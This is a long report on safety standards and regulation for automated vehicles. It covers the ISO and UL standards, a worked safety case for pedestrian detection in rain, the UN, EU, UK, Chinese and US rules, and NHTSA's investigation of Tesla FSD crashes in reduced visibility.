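The developer also has to look for hazardous scenarios it doesn't know about, for example through long drives and randomised simulation. The reflective strips in the IIHS clothing test would have been such a scenario for a maker that had never tested them. This search can give a rough idea of how often new hazards will appear, though it can't prove that none remain. If five kinds of dangerous situation each occurred only once in 10,000 hours of driving, the developer should expect to meet a new kind about once every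 2,000 hours.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, the working draft of a second edition, has been under study since 3 July 2026.

### Standards for AI and for the whole car

An engineer can usually trace an error in conventional software to a line of code, but when a trained detector misses a pedestrian in a dark coat, the cause may be a shortage of dark coats in the training images. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or PAS 8800, therefore extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. It treats a dataset much like a component that the developer must specify, design, check and maintain. Analysing the dataset should reveal a shortage of images of pedestrians crossing on rainy nights before the detector misses one on the road.

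PAS 8800 also covers the choice of metrics and thresholds, and the need to revalidate and reapprove a model after retraining. But it doesn't specify how many wet nights are enough or what miss rate is acceptable. ISO explains that AI has too many uses in cars, and changes too quickly, for detailed requirements, so each project has to make its own argument. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026, 14 months after publishing it.

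ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), or TS 5083, covers the automated driving system as a whole. The developer chooses a criterion for acceptable risk, derives safety requirements from it, and supports them with evidence from design, testing and operation. The document also covers matters such as instructions for first responders. Its worked examples include a numerical risk criterion and a validation based on collision rates, but developers don't have to adopt them. According to ISO, systems already in use or under development when the document was published are exempt.

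UL 4600 is organised around the safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. The argument must cover everything that safety depends on, including maintenance and infrastructure. The standard lists topics to help developers avoid gaps, and developers are expected to add their own. UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* calls the requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", so conforming to UL 4600 doesn't by itself show that a car is safe.

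The documents overlap, but a developer can use them together. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021), an unofficial guide by one of the standard's principal contributors, describes UL 4600 as a framework that the others fit into. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are not enough for Levels 3 to 5. ISO 21448 applies to those levels, but it covers only one source of risk, and someone still has to combine the results into a safety case for the whole car.

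### A safety case for heavy rain at night

A safety case divides a broad claim, such as "the car is acceptably safe in this city", into smaller claims that evidence can support. The table shows one branch for the example city car, with invented test results.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On lit city streets at night, in rain of 7.6 to 25 mm/h, the car finds at least 99% of pedestrians in time to stop. |
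| Argument | The car recognises such rain and slows to 30 km/h. At that speed it can stop within 11 metres. Its tracker accepts at least 99% of pedestrians before they are that close. |
| Evidence | The car slowed down in all of 60 storms in which a gauge measured such rain. It stopped within 11 metres in braking tests on wet roads. In the same 60 storms it met 300 pedestrians and tracked all of them in time. |
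| Assumption most likely to fail | Cameras on cars in service are as clean as those on the test cars. |
| Doubt the assessor should raise | If the car had missed someone, how would the maker know? |

With 300 independent encounters and no misses, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate would be just under 1%. But these encounters came from 60 storms, with five pedestrians in each, so they may not be independent. Suppose the detector misses half the pedestrians in one storm out of 20. Its overall miss rate would be 2.5%, and there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no misses in the test. So the evidence doesn't yet support the claim. The maker has to record more storms, narrow the claim, or show that the detector's performance doesn't vary this much between storms.

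The first step of the argument has a similar weakness. A car that slowed down in 60 storms out of 60 could still fail to slow down in 5% of storms. In those storms it could be travelling at up to 50 km/h and need about 26 metres to stop, so evidence about detection at 11 metres would not be enough. The maker could fix this by showing that the tracker also accepts 99% of pedestrians 26 metres away.

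The assumption that cameras are clean is likely to fail because engineers look after test cars, while a robotaxi may drive through spray all day. Recordings from clean cameras, even across many storms, don't show how the system performs with dirty ones. The maker needs a further claim, with its own evidence, that the car detects a dirty camera and cleans it or stops.

The assessor doubts the count itself. If staff counted the pedestrians by watching the car's own video, they left anyone the cameras failed to show out of the 300. Three such people, all missed by the car, would raise the upper bound from 1% to about 2.6%. The assessor should ask for an independent record, such as footage from an infrared camera or a log of planned crossings by dummies.

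### Process and pass mark

All five documents mainly prescribe a process. The developer must identify hazards, set most of the limits itself, test, and justify the result. Euro NCAP's colour bands are a pass mark because the same limits apply to every car.

ISO 21448 sets out a process but leaves the developer to choose the numerical targets. Its examples include an acceptable risk of "one accident per X km" and a test with no hazardous behaviour "during a Y hour endurance run". Suppose two makers both accept one hazardous miss per 10,000 hours. The first wants 95% confidence and drives about 30,000 hours without such a miss. The second wants only 50% and stops after about 6,900 hours without one. Both could claim to have followed the standard, because it refers only to "a sufficient level of confidence".

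Defenders of process standards can point out that a fixed test covers only what its designers thought of, and that makers can tune their cars to it, as Euro NCAP found. A process also requires developers to search for hazards that nobody has listed, and it can accommodate new technology. The guide to UL 4600 responds to the worry that a standard would lock in outdated designs by noting that UL 4600 requires no specific technology.

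The main advantage of a pass mark is that the developer can't choose a lenient one. It also lets buyers and regulators compare cars, and lets an outside laboratory check the result without reading the developer's whole argument.

Pass marks and process requirements suit different hazards. Nobody can set a pass mark for a scenario nobody has imagined, so a process is necessary there. But a pedestrian on a wet night is a known hazard, and testers can measure how often a car detects one in time. A standard could therefore add a common minimum for such cases and leave the rest to the process. Agreeing on that minimum would probably be harder than measuring a car's performance, since a strict limit might exclude some companies' sensors.

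### Who writes the standards and who checks the work

ISO's technical committee on road vehicles prepared the four ISO documents. Any national standards body interested in the subject can be represented, and governmental and non-governmental organisations also take part. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* guide, the committee that approved UL 4600 included developers, suppliers, assessment organisations, academics, consumer advocates, and US state and federal officials.

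Carmakers and their suppliers still provide much of the expertise behind the standards, so critics say the industry sets its own test. Defenders reply that these companies know the technology best, and that others sit on the committees and can object. This is a fair defence of how the standards are written, but the criticism is stronger for how they are applied. ISO defines an unreasonable risk as one that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", yet the developer usually decides what this means for its car. The developer also chooses the tests and produces the evidence.

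UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, but according to the guide, this person can work for the developer. The assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts from the development team assess its technical substance. The developer doesn't have to publish any of it. An employee may be a rigorous assessor, and an outside firm that depends on the developer's fees is not fully independent either. But without publication, outsiders can't tell whether the assessor raised the doubt about the missing pedestrians. The guide dates from 2021, and UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) revised the assessment requirements, so the details may have changed.

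The standards are also hard to consult. ISO charges 227 Swiss francs each for ISO 21448, ISO/TS 5083 and PAS 8800, though it calls the last publicly available. An Irish shop lists the superseded second edition of UL 4600 at €847.74 before tax. These sums are trivial for a carmaker but not for a student, a local journalist or a pedestrian's family. The licence for TS 5083 also forbids buyers to disclose it to third parties or use it to prompt AI tools without permission. Sales help pay for standards work, and ISO offers free previews, including the definitions in ISO 21448. But the previews omit most of the requirements, so an outsider can't use them to check a company's claim to have met a standard.

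### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, including some used in healthcare, education, employment and law enforcement, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. They also have to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. If a system keeps learning after its release, the provider has to limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into it. The Act leaves cars mostly to vehicle approval law, so Article 15 is relevant here mainly as an example of robustness rules for other AI systems.

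The details are meant to come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Providers don't have to follow them, but those that do are presumed to meet the corresponding part of the law. Tamponi and colleagues report that two of the standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, accepted the request in May 2023, and that by late 2025 their joint committee had published 15 AI standards and was working on 25 more items. The original deadline was 30 April 2025, but by late 2025 the committee expected to finish in early 2026.

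The planned documents included a framework for trustworthy AI, which covered robustness among other topics, and separate specifications for computer vision and language models. At that point, the only international robustness standard the EU had adopted was the 2021 ISO/IEC report with the phrase "under any circumstances". The report surveys methods for neural networks, but the provider sets the pass mark.

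### General standards or sector-specific ones

Tamponi and colleagues argue that general standards alone can't close this gap. Which disturbances matter, which measure to use and how large a drop in performance to tolerate all depend on the system's use, its data and the type of model. If a standard leaves these choices open, providers may make them arbitrarily and comply only formally. They therefore propose a layered approach, in which general standards would supply shared terms and principles, and sector standards would list the likely disturbances and suitable tests. A public repository would collect methods and experience between official updates.

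The Commission's Joint Research Centre prefers a small number of general requirements, with sector-specific ones only where strictly necessary. Tamponi and colleagues accept that general standards are more efficient to write and maintain. General standards also give companies that sell to several sectors one set of terms, and they cover new uses that have no sector committee yet. But the Centre also wants these standards to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" for specific uses, which Tamponi and colleagues consider hardly feasible.

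ISO/IEC's draft standard on statistical methods, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 3* (2025), applies to a speech recogniser as well as to a car. It requires the developer to set a threshold before the tests, justify it in the documentation, and repeat the assessment during use, more often where the risk is higher. This would rule out some bad practice in any sector, such as choosing the threshold after seeing the results. But a standard this general can't prevent a developer from setting a lenient threshold and writing a plausible justification for it.

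Tamponi and colleagues are right that someone has to supply the missing content, but a sector standard may not be specific enough either. PAS 8800 applies only to road vehicles and still gives no miss rate, partly because it covers everything from pedestrian detectors to ISO's example of an engine controller that uses AI. Even within medicine, the researchers in the two studies that Tamponi and colleagues compare needed different tests. The most useful standards would probably each cover one task and one hazard, such as detecting pedestrians on city streets at night. Writing hundreds of them would be slow, so it makes sense to start with the hazards that cause the most harm.

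The repository could help keep the standards current, but companies may be reluctant to share their failures with competitors. Tamponi and colleagues do not say what would persuade companies to do so.

### Why driving is easier to standardise than a general-purpose model

A general-purpose AI model, such as one behind a chatbot, can write code, summarise a contract or answer a medical question. Its robustness has the same four parts as a self-driving car's: a target, a modifier, a domain and a tolerance. For the car, the target is the share of pedestrians detected in time, which testers can measure. They can also measure modifiers such as rain, in millimetres per hour, and light, in lux. The maker can limit the domain by keeping the car off the road in snow.

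Measurable conditions also let testers generalise from a few tests. Rain of 5 mm/h lies between 2.5 and 7.6, so if a car does well at both, it will probably do well at 5. There is no similar scale for how people phrase a question. If each word of a 20-word question can be replaced by either of two synonyms, the question has about 3.5 billion versions. A tester can try only a tiny sample, and good results on two versions are weak evidence about a third. A small change such as adding "not" may also change the correct answer, so the tester first has to decide whether the answer should stay the same.

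The target is also harder to define. People usually agree on whether a pedestrian is in the road, but they may disagree on whether a summary is good. The developer can't foresee every use of the model, so it can't know which errors matter most. Research cited by Tamponi and colleagues suggests that benchmarks can also become obsolete within months.

The contrast is weaker for parts of driving that have no physical scale, such as judging whether someone at the kerb is about to cross, and for general-purpose models with a single, well-defined job. Tamponi and colleagues mention MedFuzz, which tests language models on medical questions by adding misleading details about the patient. A hospital could use such a test to set a limit on how many correct answers become wrong when someone adds an irrelevant detail. This requirement would have the same form as the one for the car, but it would apply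 only to medical questions. The hospital would need another requirement before using the same model to summarise patient records.

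## What regulators require before a car is allowed on the road

In many countries, a maker has to convince the government, as well as its own assessor, that a car is safe. Under type approval, an authority approves a vehicle before sale. Under self-certification, the maker declares that the vehicle complies and the authority checks afterwards. On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two texts on automated driving systems (ADS), which together cover both arrangements. Both texts require a safety case, but neither sets a maximum miss rate or a fixed test in rain or fog.

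### The legal force of the two UN texts

Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) falls under a 1998 agreement. Twelve parties to the agreement voted for it, including the United States, China, the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. GTR 26 doesn't bind carmakers directly. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party should start its own process for adopting some or all of the text into national law, and give written notice if it decides it can't. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that Canada still has to pass domestic regulations before the framework is enforceable there.

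UN Regulation No. 185 is still a draft under a 1958 agreement whose parties recognise one another's approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties of the draft on 30 July 2026. It will be adopted six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of them object. It would enter into force the same day, except in countries that object or opt out of applying it from that date. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the new rules would take effect in about a month, but Regulation 185 will take longer.

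Because countries recognise each other's approvals, the judgement of the first authority is very important. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026) records that Switzerland asked whether the draft's provision on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to those that receive an approval from abroad. The British delegate replied that it applied only to those that grant one. An authority with little experience of snow could therefore assess a system meant for Norwegian winters.

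### What the maker has to show

The two texts are meant to contain the same technical requirements. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the American law firm Sidley, quotes several from the January 2026 draft of GTR 26, which experts revised before the vote. The table combines these requirements with later guidance.

| Subject | What the rules require | What they leave open |
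|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | a description of the operational design domain (ODD), including weather, light, roads and traffic | which conditions to include |
| Road users | the car detects and responds to whatever is relevant to its driving, and does not cause a collision | the share of pedestrians it must detect, and how early |
| Leaving the ODD | a safe fallback or handover | how the car reaches a stop, and where |
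| Testing | simulation, track tests and road tests, with proof that the simulation is credible | fixed procedures and numerical limits |
| Safety case | claims, arguments and evidence that no unreasonable risk remains | how much evidence is enough |

The requirement on road users sets no numerical threshold, but when a collision is unavoidable, it does require the car to "aim to mitigate its severity". Uber's test car in Tempe would have had trouble meeting that requirement, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

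But the maker and the authority still have to agree on what is relevant to the car's driving. A proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would add children and animals, including those under the vehicle, to the examples of safety-relevant objects in the official guidance. The detectors that Li and colleagues tested missed children much more often than adults, and the proposal would give an assessor a reason to ask for separate figures for children.

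When the car reaches the limits of its operational design domain (ODD), it may have to enter a minimal risk condition, which the UN texts call a mitigated risk condition. Guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs describes a car that has fully stopped with its parking brake on, which could be in its lane, on the hard shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking space. These places differ greatly in risk, especially in fog, so the maker has to justify its choice for each condition in which the car might stop.

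The rules for handing over to a human also need more work. In autumn 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed several changes (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). If there were too little time for a handover, the car would have to go straight to its fallback. The person taking over would have to be physically able to operate the controls, and when the handover began, the car would switch off any film or game it was showing. These changes would matter if, for example, a car drove into a fog bank while its user was watching a film.

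The rules also bar systems that modify themselves by learning while they drive, according to Bennett Jones. A car can't, for example, retrain itself on the road to handle an unfamiliar kind of snow. The software an authority has assessed therefore changes only when the maker decides to change it.

Authorities judge whether a maker's test methods suit its claims, and may require demonstrations, audits or tests beyond those the maker offers. One authority could therefore insist on a wet-night test for the example city car, while another might accept simulation and a written argument. According to a British paper from September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), some requirements in Regulation 185 have no specific provision for assessing them, and some assessment provisions match no requirement. The paper lists aligning, simplifying or removing the assessment section as options. Until the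 parties settle this, two competent assessors could reasonably check different things.

### The competent and careful driver in fog

Under the UN texts, an automated driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This standard is higher than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or speeding. If such drivers covered 10% of the distance but caused half the crashes, a car that matched the average would crash about 80% more often per kilometre than the other drivers.

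In a guidance proposal recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, the competent and careful driver is a general concept, not a fixed model. Carmakers would explain how they apply it. They could compare the car with a model of a reference driver, rules for good driving behaviour, or data on real drivers, and could combine these approaches, none of which is presumed better than the others. The approaches may produce similar results on a clear day but can differ considerably in fog.

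Suppose a human driver can see a pedestrian in a dark coat from 40 metres in fog, while a self-driving car can reliably detect her only from 20 metres. Road engineers assume a driver takes 2.5 seconds to react and brakes at 3.4 metres per second squared, so the human driver can stop in time from speeds of up to 36 km/h. The self-driving car reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so it can stop in time from up to 43 km/h.

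A speed of 43 km/h is acceptable if the test is whether the car avoids this collision as the careful driver would, but the limit is 36 km/h if the car must also drive as that driver would. The first test is closer to what matters to the pedestrian, but at 43 km/h the car has no margin if the maker has overestimated the detection distance. At 36 km/h it stops in about 15 metres, with 5 metres to spare.

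The answer also depends on the driver model. If the reference driver reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the careful speed rises to 50 km/h, too fast for the car to stop within 20 metres. Assuming this more capable driver therefore permits a higher speed, but it also requires the car to avoid more collisions with people who step out suddenly, because such a driver could avoid them. A maker that can choose the test and the driver model separately could choose the lenient version of each.

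Crash data offer little help. In the National Academies' figures for 2010 to 2020, about 98% of American pedestrian deaths happened in clear, cloudy or rainy weather, which leaves roughly 100 deaths a year nationwide for fog, snow and all other conditions. To calculate a risk per mile, a maker would also have to know how far people drove in fog of each density. The data include drivers who went too fast for the conditions. The guidance proposal calls for suitable selection and interpretation of such data, but a maker can hardly identify the careful drivers from crash records alone.

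In very dense fog, a careful driver might not drive. The maker could exclude such fog from the car's operational design domain, but the car would still have to recognise it and stop safely. An authority could reduce choice by fixing one reference driver for fog and asking for the car's results under both tests.

### How the main rules compare

| Rules | Who judges before the car is used | Against what measure | Is a test in rain or fog compulsory? |
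|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | the type approval authority | a competent and careful human driver | no fixed test |
| GTR 26 | an assessor designated under national rules | the same | no fixed test |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | the approval authority or its technical service | overall risk no higher than with a manually driven vehicle | the maker must address rain and fog, but the definitions fix no level to test |
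| UK Automated Vehicles Act | the Secretary of State | careful and competent human drivers | none in the Act |
| China's GB 44721:2026 | the state, through vehicle approval | a mandatory national standard based on the draft GTR | any fixed test would be a Chinese addition to the UN text |
| US federal rules | the maker | general vehicle safety standards | no |

### The European Union

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies to fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, and to automated valet parking. EU member states still decide how such vehicles may operate in traffic.

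The regulation's definition of operational safety covers missed detections, fog, rain, shadows and sunlight, and its examples of critical scenarios include heavy rain and low sun glaring into cameras. It also allows a lower maximum speed in bad weather, much like the equal-risk rule. A maker therefore can't leave rain out of its safety argument if the car may drive in it. But the definitions don't set a threshold for heavy rain in millimetres per hour.

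The definition of acceptable risk can also be read in two ways. The European Commission defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle "in comparable transportation services and situations". Suppose human drivers are equally safe in dry and wet weather, and a robotaxi has half their risk in dry weather but five times their risk in rain. If 5% of its driving is in rain, its overall risk is about 27% below theirs. The robotaxi would pass if "overall" means an average across all its driving, but it would fail if "comparable situations" means that its driving in rain must be compared with human driving in rain. The second reading protects pedestrians in wet weather, and an authority can apply it by asking for results in each condition.

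Until 2026, makers could register at most 1,500 vehicles of each driverless type a year in the EU. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step towards lifting that limit, starting with valet parking. It limits the car to 30 km/h and requires it to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria, so this is closer to a fixed test than anything in the UN texts.

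The regulation weakens several of its tests by letting the maker specify the "smallest relevant object", defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. If the system can detect a standing six-year-old but not a crouching toddler, the maker could name the six-year-old, and the car would pass without being tested on the toddler. The authority can prevent this by requiring further scenarios. It can also add conditions such as darkness or a wet road to the test with an object in the car's path, but the regulation doesn't oblige it to.

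The AI Act has only an indirect effect on these vehicles. Article 2(2) exempts high-risk AI in products under vehicle approval law from most of the Act, including Article 15 on robustness. Article 109 instead requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes technical rules under the EU's vehicle safety regulation. The Act's robustness requirement can therefore affect cars only through rules such as Regulation 2022/1426. The recitals of the valet parking amendment don't mention the Act, but the Commission adopted that amendment before most of the Act began to apply, so the next one will be a better test of whether Article 109 changes anything.

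### Britain and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a separate authorisation to ordinary vehicle approval. The Secretary of State must decide whether a car can drive itself safely and legally, taking into account a statement of safety principles that the government must publish. Those principles must aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. In June 2025 the government said it planned to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027.

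The Act sets no limits for weather, so these have to come from the safety principles, later regulations or the conditions of an authorisation. The principles could, for example, state that a good average result can't make up for a poor one on wet nights. Without such a statement, the comparison with human drivers, like the EU's overall risk, leaves open whether a car could pass on its average despite performing poorly in some conditions.

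China published a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it covers cars, buses and trucks with Level 3 or Level 4 systems, and applies to new types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. If the user of a Level 3 car fails to take over, the car must carry out a manoeuvre that reduces the risk and be capable of changing lanes to do so. This goes further than the UN guidance, which lists stopping in the lane as one possible end state.

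At a UN meeting in January 2026, China's delegate said China's national rules would build on the draft GTR and add more detailed provisions. Carmakers that sell in both China and Europe may therefore have to meet detailed Chinese requirements and write a broader safety case. If the Chinese tests prove useful, European authorities could ask for the same results without waiting for a change in UN rules.

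### The United States

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no federal standard specifically covers automated driving systems. A driverless car must still meet the ordinary federal standards that apply to it, including the emergency-braking rule, FMVSS 127, once it takes effect. NHTSA does not approve the driving software before release and relies mainly on investigations and recalls if a car proves unsafe.

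The American vote for GTR 26 did not change this. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States won't turn the text into federal regulations. One obstacle is that federal law requires safety standards to be specific and objective, while a safety case requires someone to judge whether a risk is reasonable. It is far easier for a court to check whether a car touched a dummy than whether its maker's argument was good enough. Sidley still expects GTR 26 to influence American regulators and give makers a common benchmark.

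NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. It opened a consultation on 31 July 2026, with comments due by 31 July 2027, and the possible chapters include safety cases, testing and the capabilities an automated driving system should have. A company can launch a service without following the guidance, but it could still matter if insurers, courts or states begin to expect companies to follow it. Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act in February 2026. The bill would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and is meant to replace differing state rules with a federal framework.

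For now, some states decide whether driverless cars can operate on their roads. California requires permits, and its 2018 rules for driverless deployment told makers to identify conditions, such as snow, fog and wet roads, in which their cars could not operate reliably. The rules set no minimum standard for performance. The state can also restrict a service after launch, as it did when it barred Waymo from highways in November 2026. Texas passed a law in 2025 that requires state authorisation for commercial driverless services, though it relies largely on companies' own statements. Replacing state rules would spare companies from meeting many different sets of requirements, but it could also remove the only government check before launch unless Congress created a federal one.

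### Flexible safety cases or fixed pass marks

The industry's main argument for safety cases is that they leave room for innovation. After the June vote, the carmakers' association OICA and the suppliers' association CLEPA said the approach would ensure a high level of safety while keeping that flexibility. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) similarly describes the texts as focused on outcomes. Cars differ in their sensors and where they drive, so a heavy-rain test, for example, would be pointless for a shuttle that runs only in dry weather. A safety case can also cover dangers that no common test includes.

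The Netherlands has proposed going further in this direction with a management system for AI, which would govern how companies collect data, train models and control changes. One stated benefit is that authorities would not need AI tests for each product or have to reapprove every model update. That would save time, but a fixed test may be most useful when a model is updated. A maker could run the same wet-night recordings through each new version, and the authority could see at once whether the miss rate had risen.

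The case for pass marks is stronger where countries recognise one another's approvals. Suppose one authority demands 95% confidence that a car misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians in rain, and another accepts 50%. Meeting the lower requirement takes less than a quarter as many encounters. A maker that can choose where to apply has a reason to go to the second authority, and other countries then have to rely on that authority's judgement. A common minimum would remove that incentive.

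Japan has asked the UN working group to consider rules for end-to-end driving models because outsiders can see little of how these models reach decisions, and investigators may struggle to reproduce a failure or find its cause. A safety case for such a model can't easily argue step by step from detector to tracker to brakes, so it has to rely more on how the whole car performs, which fixed tests also measure.

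Regulators are already more willing to set fixed night tests for emergency braking than for self-driving systems. FMVSS 127 sets pass marks for braking in the dark. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working group on emergency braking agreed in Tokyo in November 2026 that night tests with pedestrians were a priority. Because self-driving systems replace the human driver, it is hard to justify leaving them without a common night test when emergency braking, which only backs up the driver, has one.

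Setting a limit for rain would take longer, since laboratories can't yet reproduce rain as reliably as darkness. Authorities could begin by requiring every maker to report the same measurement, such as the distance at which its car tracks 99% of pedestrians at a stated rain rate, and set a minimum once they have enough results to compare. The motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* describes the UN rules as the beginning of an evolving framework rather than definitive validation of the technology. The working group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with the final proposals due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

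## Monitoring, investigation and recall after release

American carmakers don't need approval for their driving software, so NHTSA often learns that a system performs badly in fog or glare only after a crash. Its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) began this way. Despite its name, FSD is driver assistance, so a human has to watch the road and step in. Tesla calls it a "partial automation system" in a letter to NHTSA, *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024). Tesla now sells it in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Forced To Rename 'Full-Self Driving' In Europe Due To Regulatory Pressure* (2026), but has kept the old name in the United States.

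### Nine crashes in reduced visibility

On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, covering about 2.4 million Teslas. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes four crashes that happened after a car with FSD engaged entered an area where sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions reduced visibility. One of the cars struck and killed a pedestrian.

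On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which now covers about 3.2 million vehicles. By then it had linked nine crashes to the problem, one of them fatal, and was looking at six more incidents. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) sets out the findings of the first stage. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In further crashes identified from Tesla's answers, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

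NHTSA doesn't define "immediately before" in seconds. With the reaction time and braking that road engineers assume, a driver at 100 km/h needs about 183 metres to stop, a distance the car covers in 6.6 seconds at that speed. Even if the driver brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, an alert less than 4.5 seconds before the car reaches a stopped vehicle would come too late to avoid a collision.

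Tesla began developing an update to its degradation detection on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. That doesn't mean the update would have prevented those three, and it implies that the other six would probably have happened anyway. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it didn't know which cars had the update.

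The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Nine Teslas crashed in reduced visibility with FSD in use, and one killed a pedestrian | reported to NHTSA, which counts all nine in its case |
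| FSD missed the poor visibility or warned too late | NHTSA's finding for the crashes it has reviewed |
| The updated version has the same weakness | a concern that NHTSA is still investigating |
| The weakness is a safety defect | alleged |
| Radar would have prevented the crashes | not established |

FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, citing Reuters, reports that Tesla says FSD handles most of the driving but requires an attentive driver who intervenes when necessary. A driver who can no longer see the road through fog should take over without waiting for an alert. The argument for relying on the driver is weaker for glare, which can blind a camera while a driver using a sun visor still sees well and notices nothing wrong. A driver can also be at fault in a crash that a design flaw helped cause, as the NTSB found in Tempe.

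### How NHTSA looks for a defect without a pass mark

US law requires a recall when a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety, but it doesn't set a number of crashes or a miss rate that proves such a defect. NHTSA has to build its case from several kinds of evidence.

Monitoring after release starts with crash reports. Under NHTSA's Standing General Order of 2021, companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance. NHTSA learned of seven of the nine crashes through these reports or the news media, and of the other two through Tesla. A single crash in fog could have many causes, but several crashes in which the same system gave no timely warning suggest a common cause.

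NHTSA then asks the company for its records. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) asked for crash logs, software changes and every alert related to poor visibility. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent on 2 July 2026, contains 24 more detailed requests. Failing to answer fully can cost Tesla up to $27,874 per violation per day. Among other things, NHTSA wants to know:

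- the greatest distance at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare
- how long it takes to recognise poor visibility, and then to alert the driver
- how often its monitor raises false alarms and how often it misses poor visibility
- why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime
- whether Tesla has made FSD brake less often for false detections in poor visibility, and whether it then missed more real hazards

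The first request is close to the measurement needed for a robustness requirement. If Tesla's answer showed that FSD detects vehicles at 150 metres in clear air and 40 metres in fog, NHTSA could calculate whether the car slows down enough in fog without waiting for more crashes.

NHTSA also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant. Its letter doesn't describe the document's contents, and the title alone doesn't prove anything about the nine crashes.

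Other requests concern what drivers believe. When someone posted that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Elon Musk replied that it "can operate in all conditions", and NHTSA has asked Tesla whether this is accurate. Drivers choose where to use FSD, so a claim like this affects safety by encouraging them to leave it on in fog.

Tesla had until 12 August to reply. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the answers, including those on the crashes, the alerts and the radar document. The investigation was still under way in October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

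An engineering analysis can end with a recall, which the company may start itself or NHTSA may seek to order, or with NHTSA closing the case. For software, a recall often means an update sent over the air, so the cars never visit a workshop. On the day it sent Tesla the 24 requests, NHTSA closed a separate investigation of 695,000 Teslas that had slowed down unexpectedly. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) gives the reason as a low demonstrated hazard. (Another open case, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) describes, concerns FSD and traffic violations.)

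This approach can catch a fault that nobody thought to test for, but it is slow, and in this case it began after someone had died. The investigation might also exclude a car that missed the pedestrian on a wet night, because NHTSA limits "reduced visibility" to conditions the car can't clear and notes that wipers and headlights may clear ordinary rain and darkness. But headlights don't give a detector the same visibility as daylight, and IIHS found no benefit from pedestrian braking systems on unlit roads.

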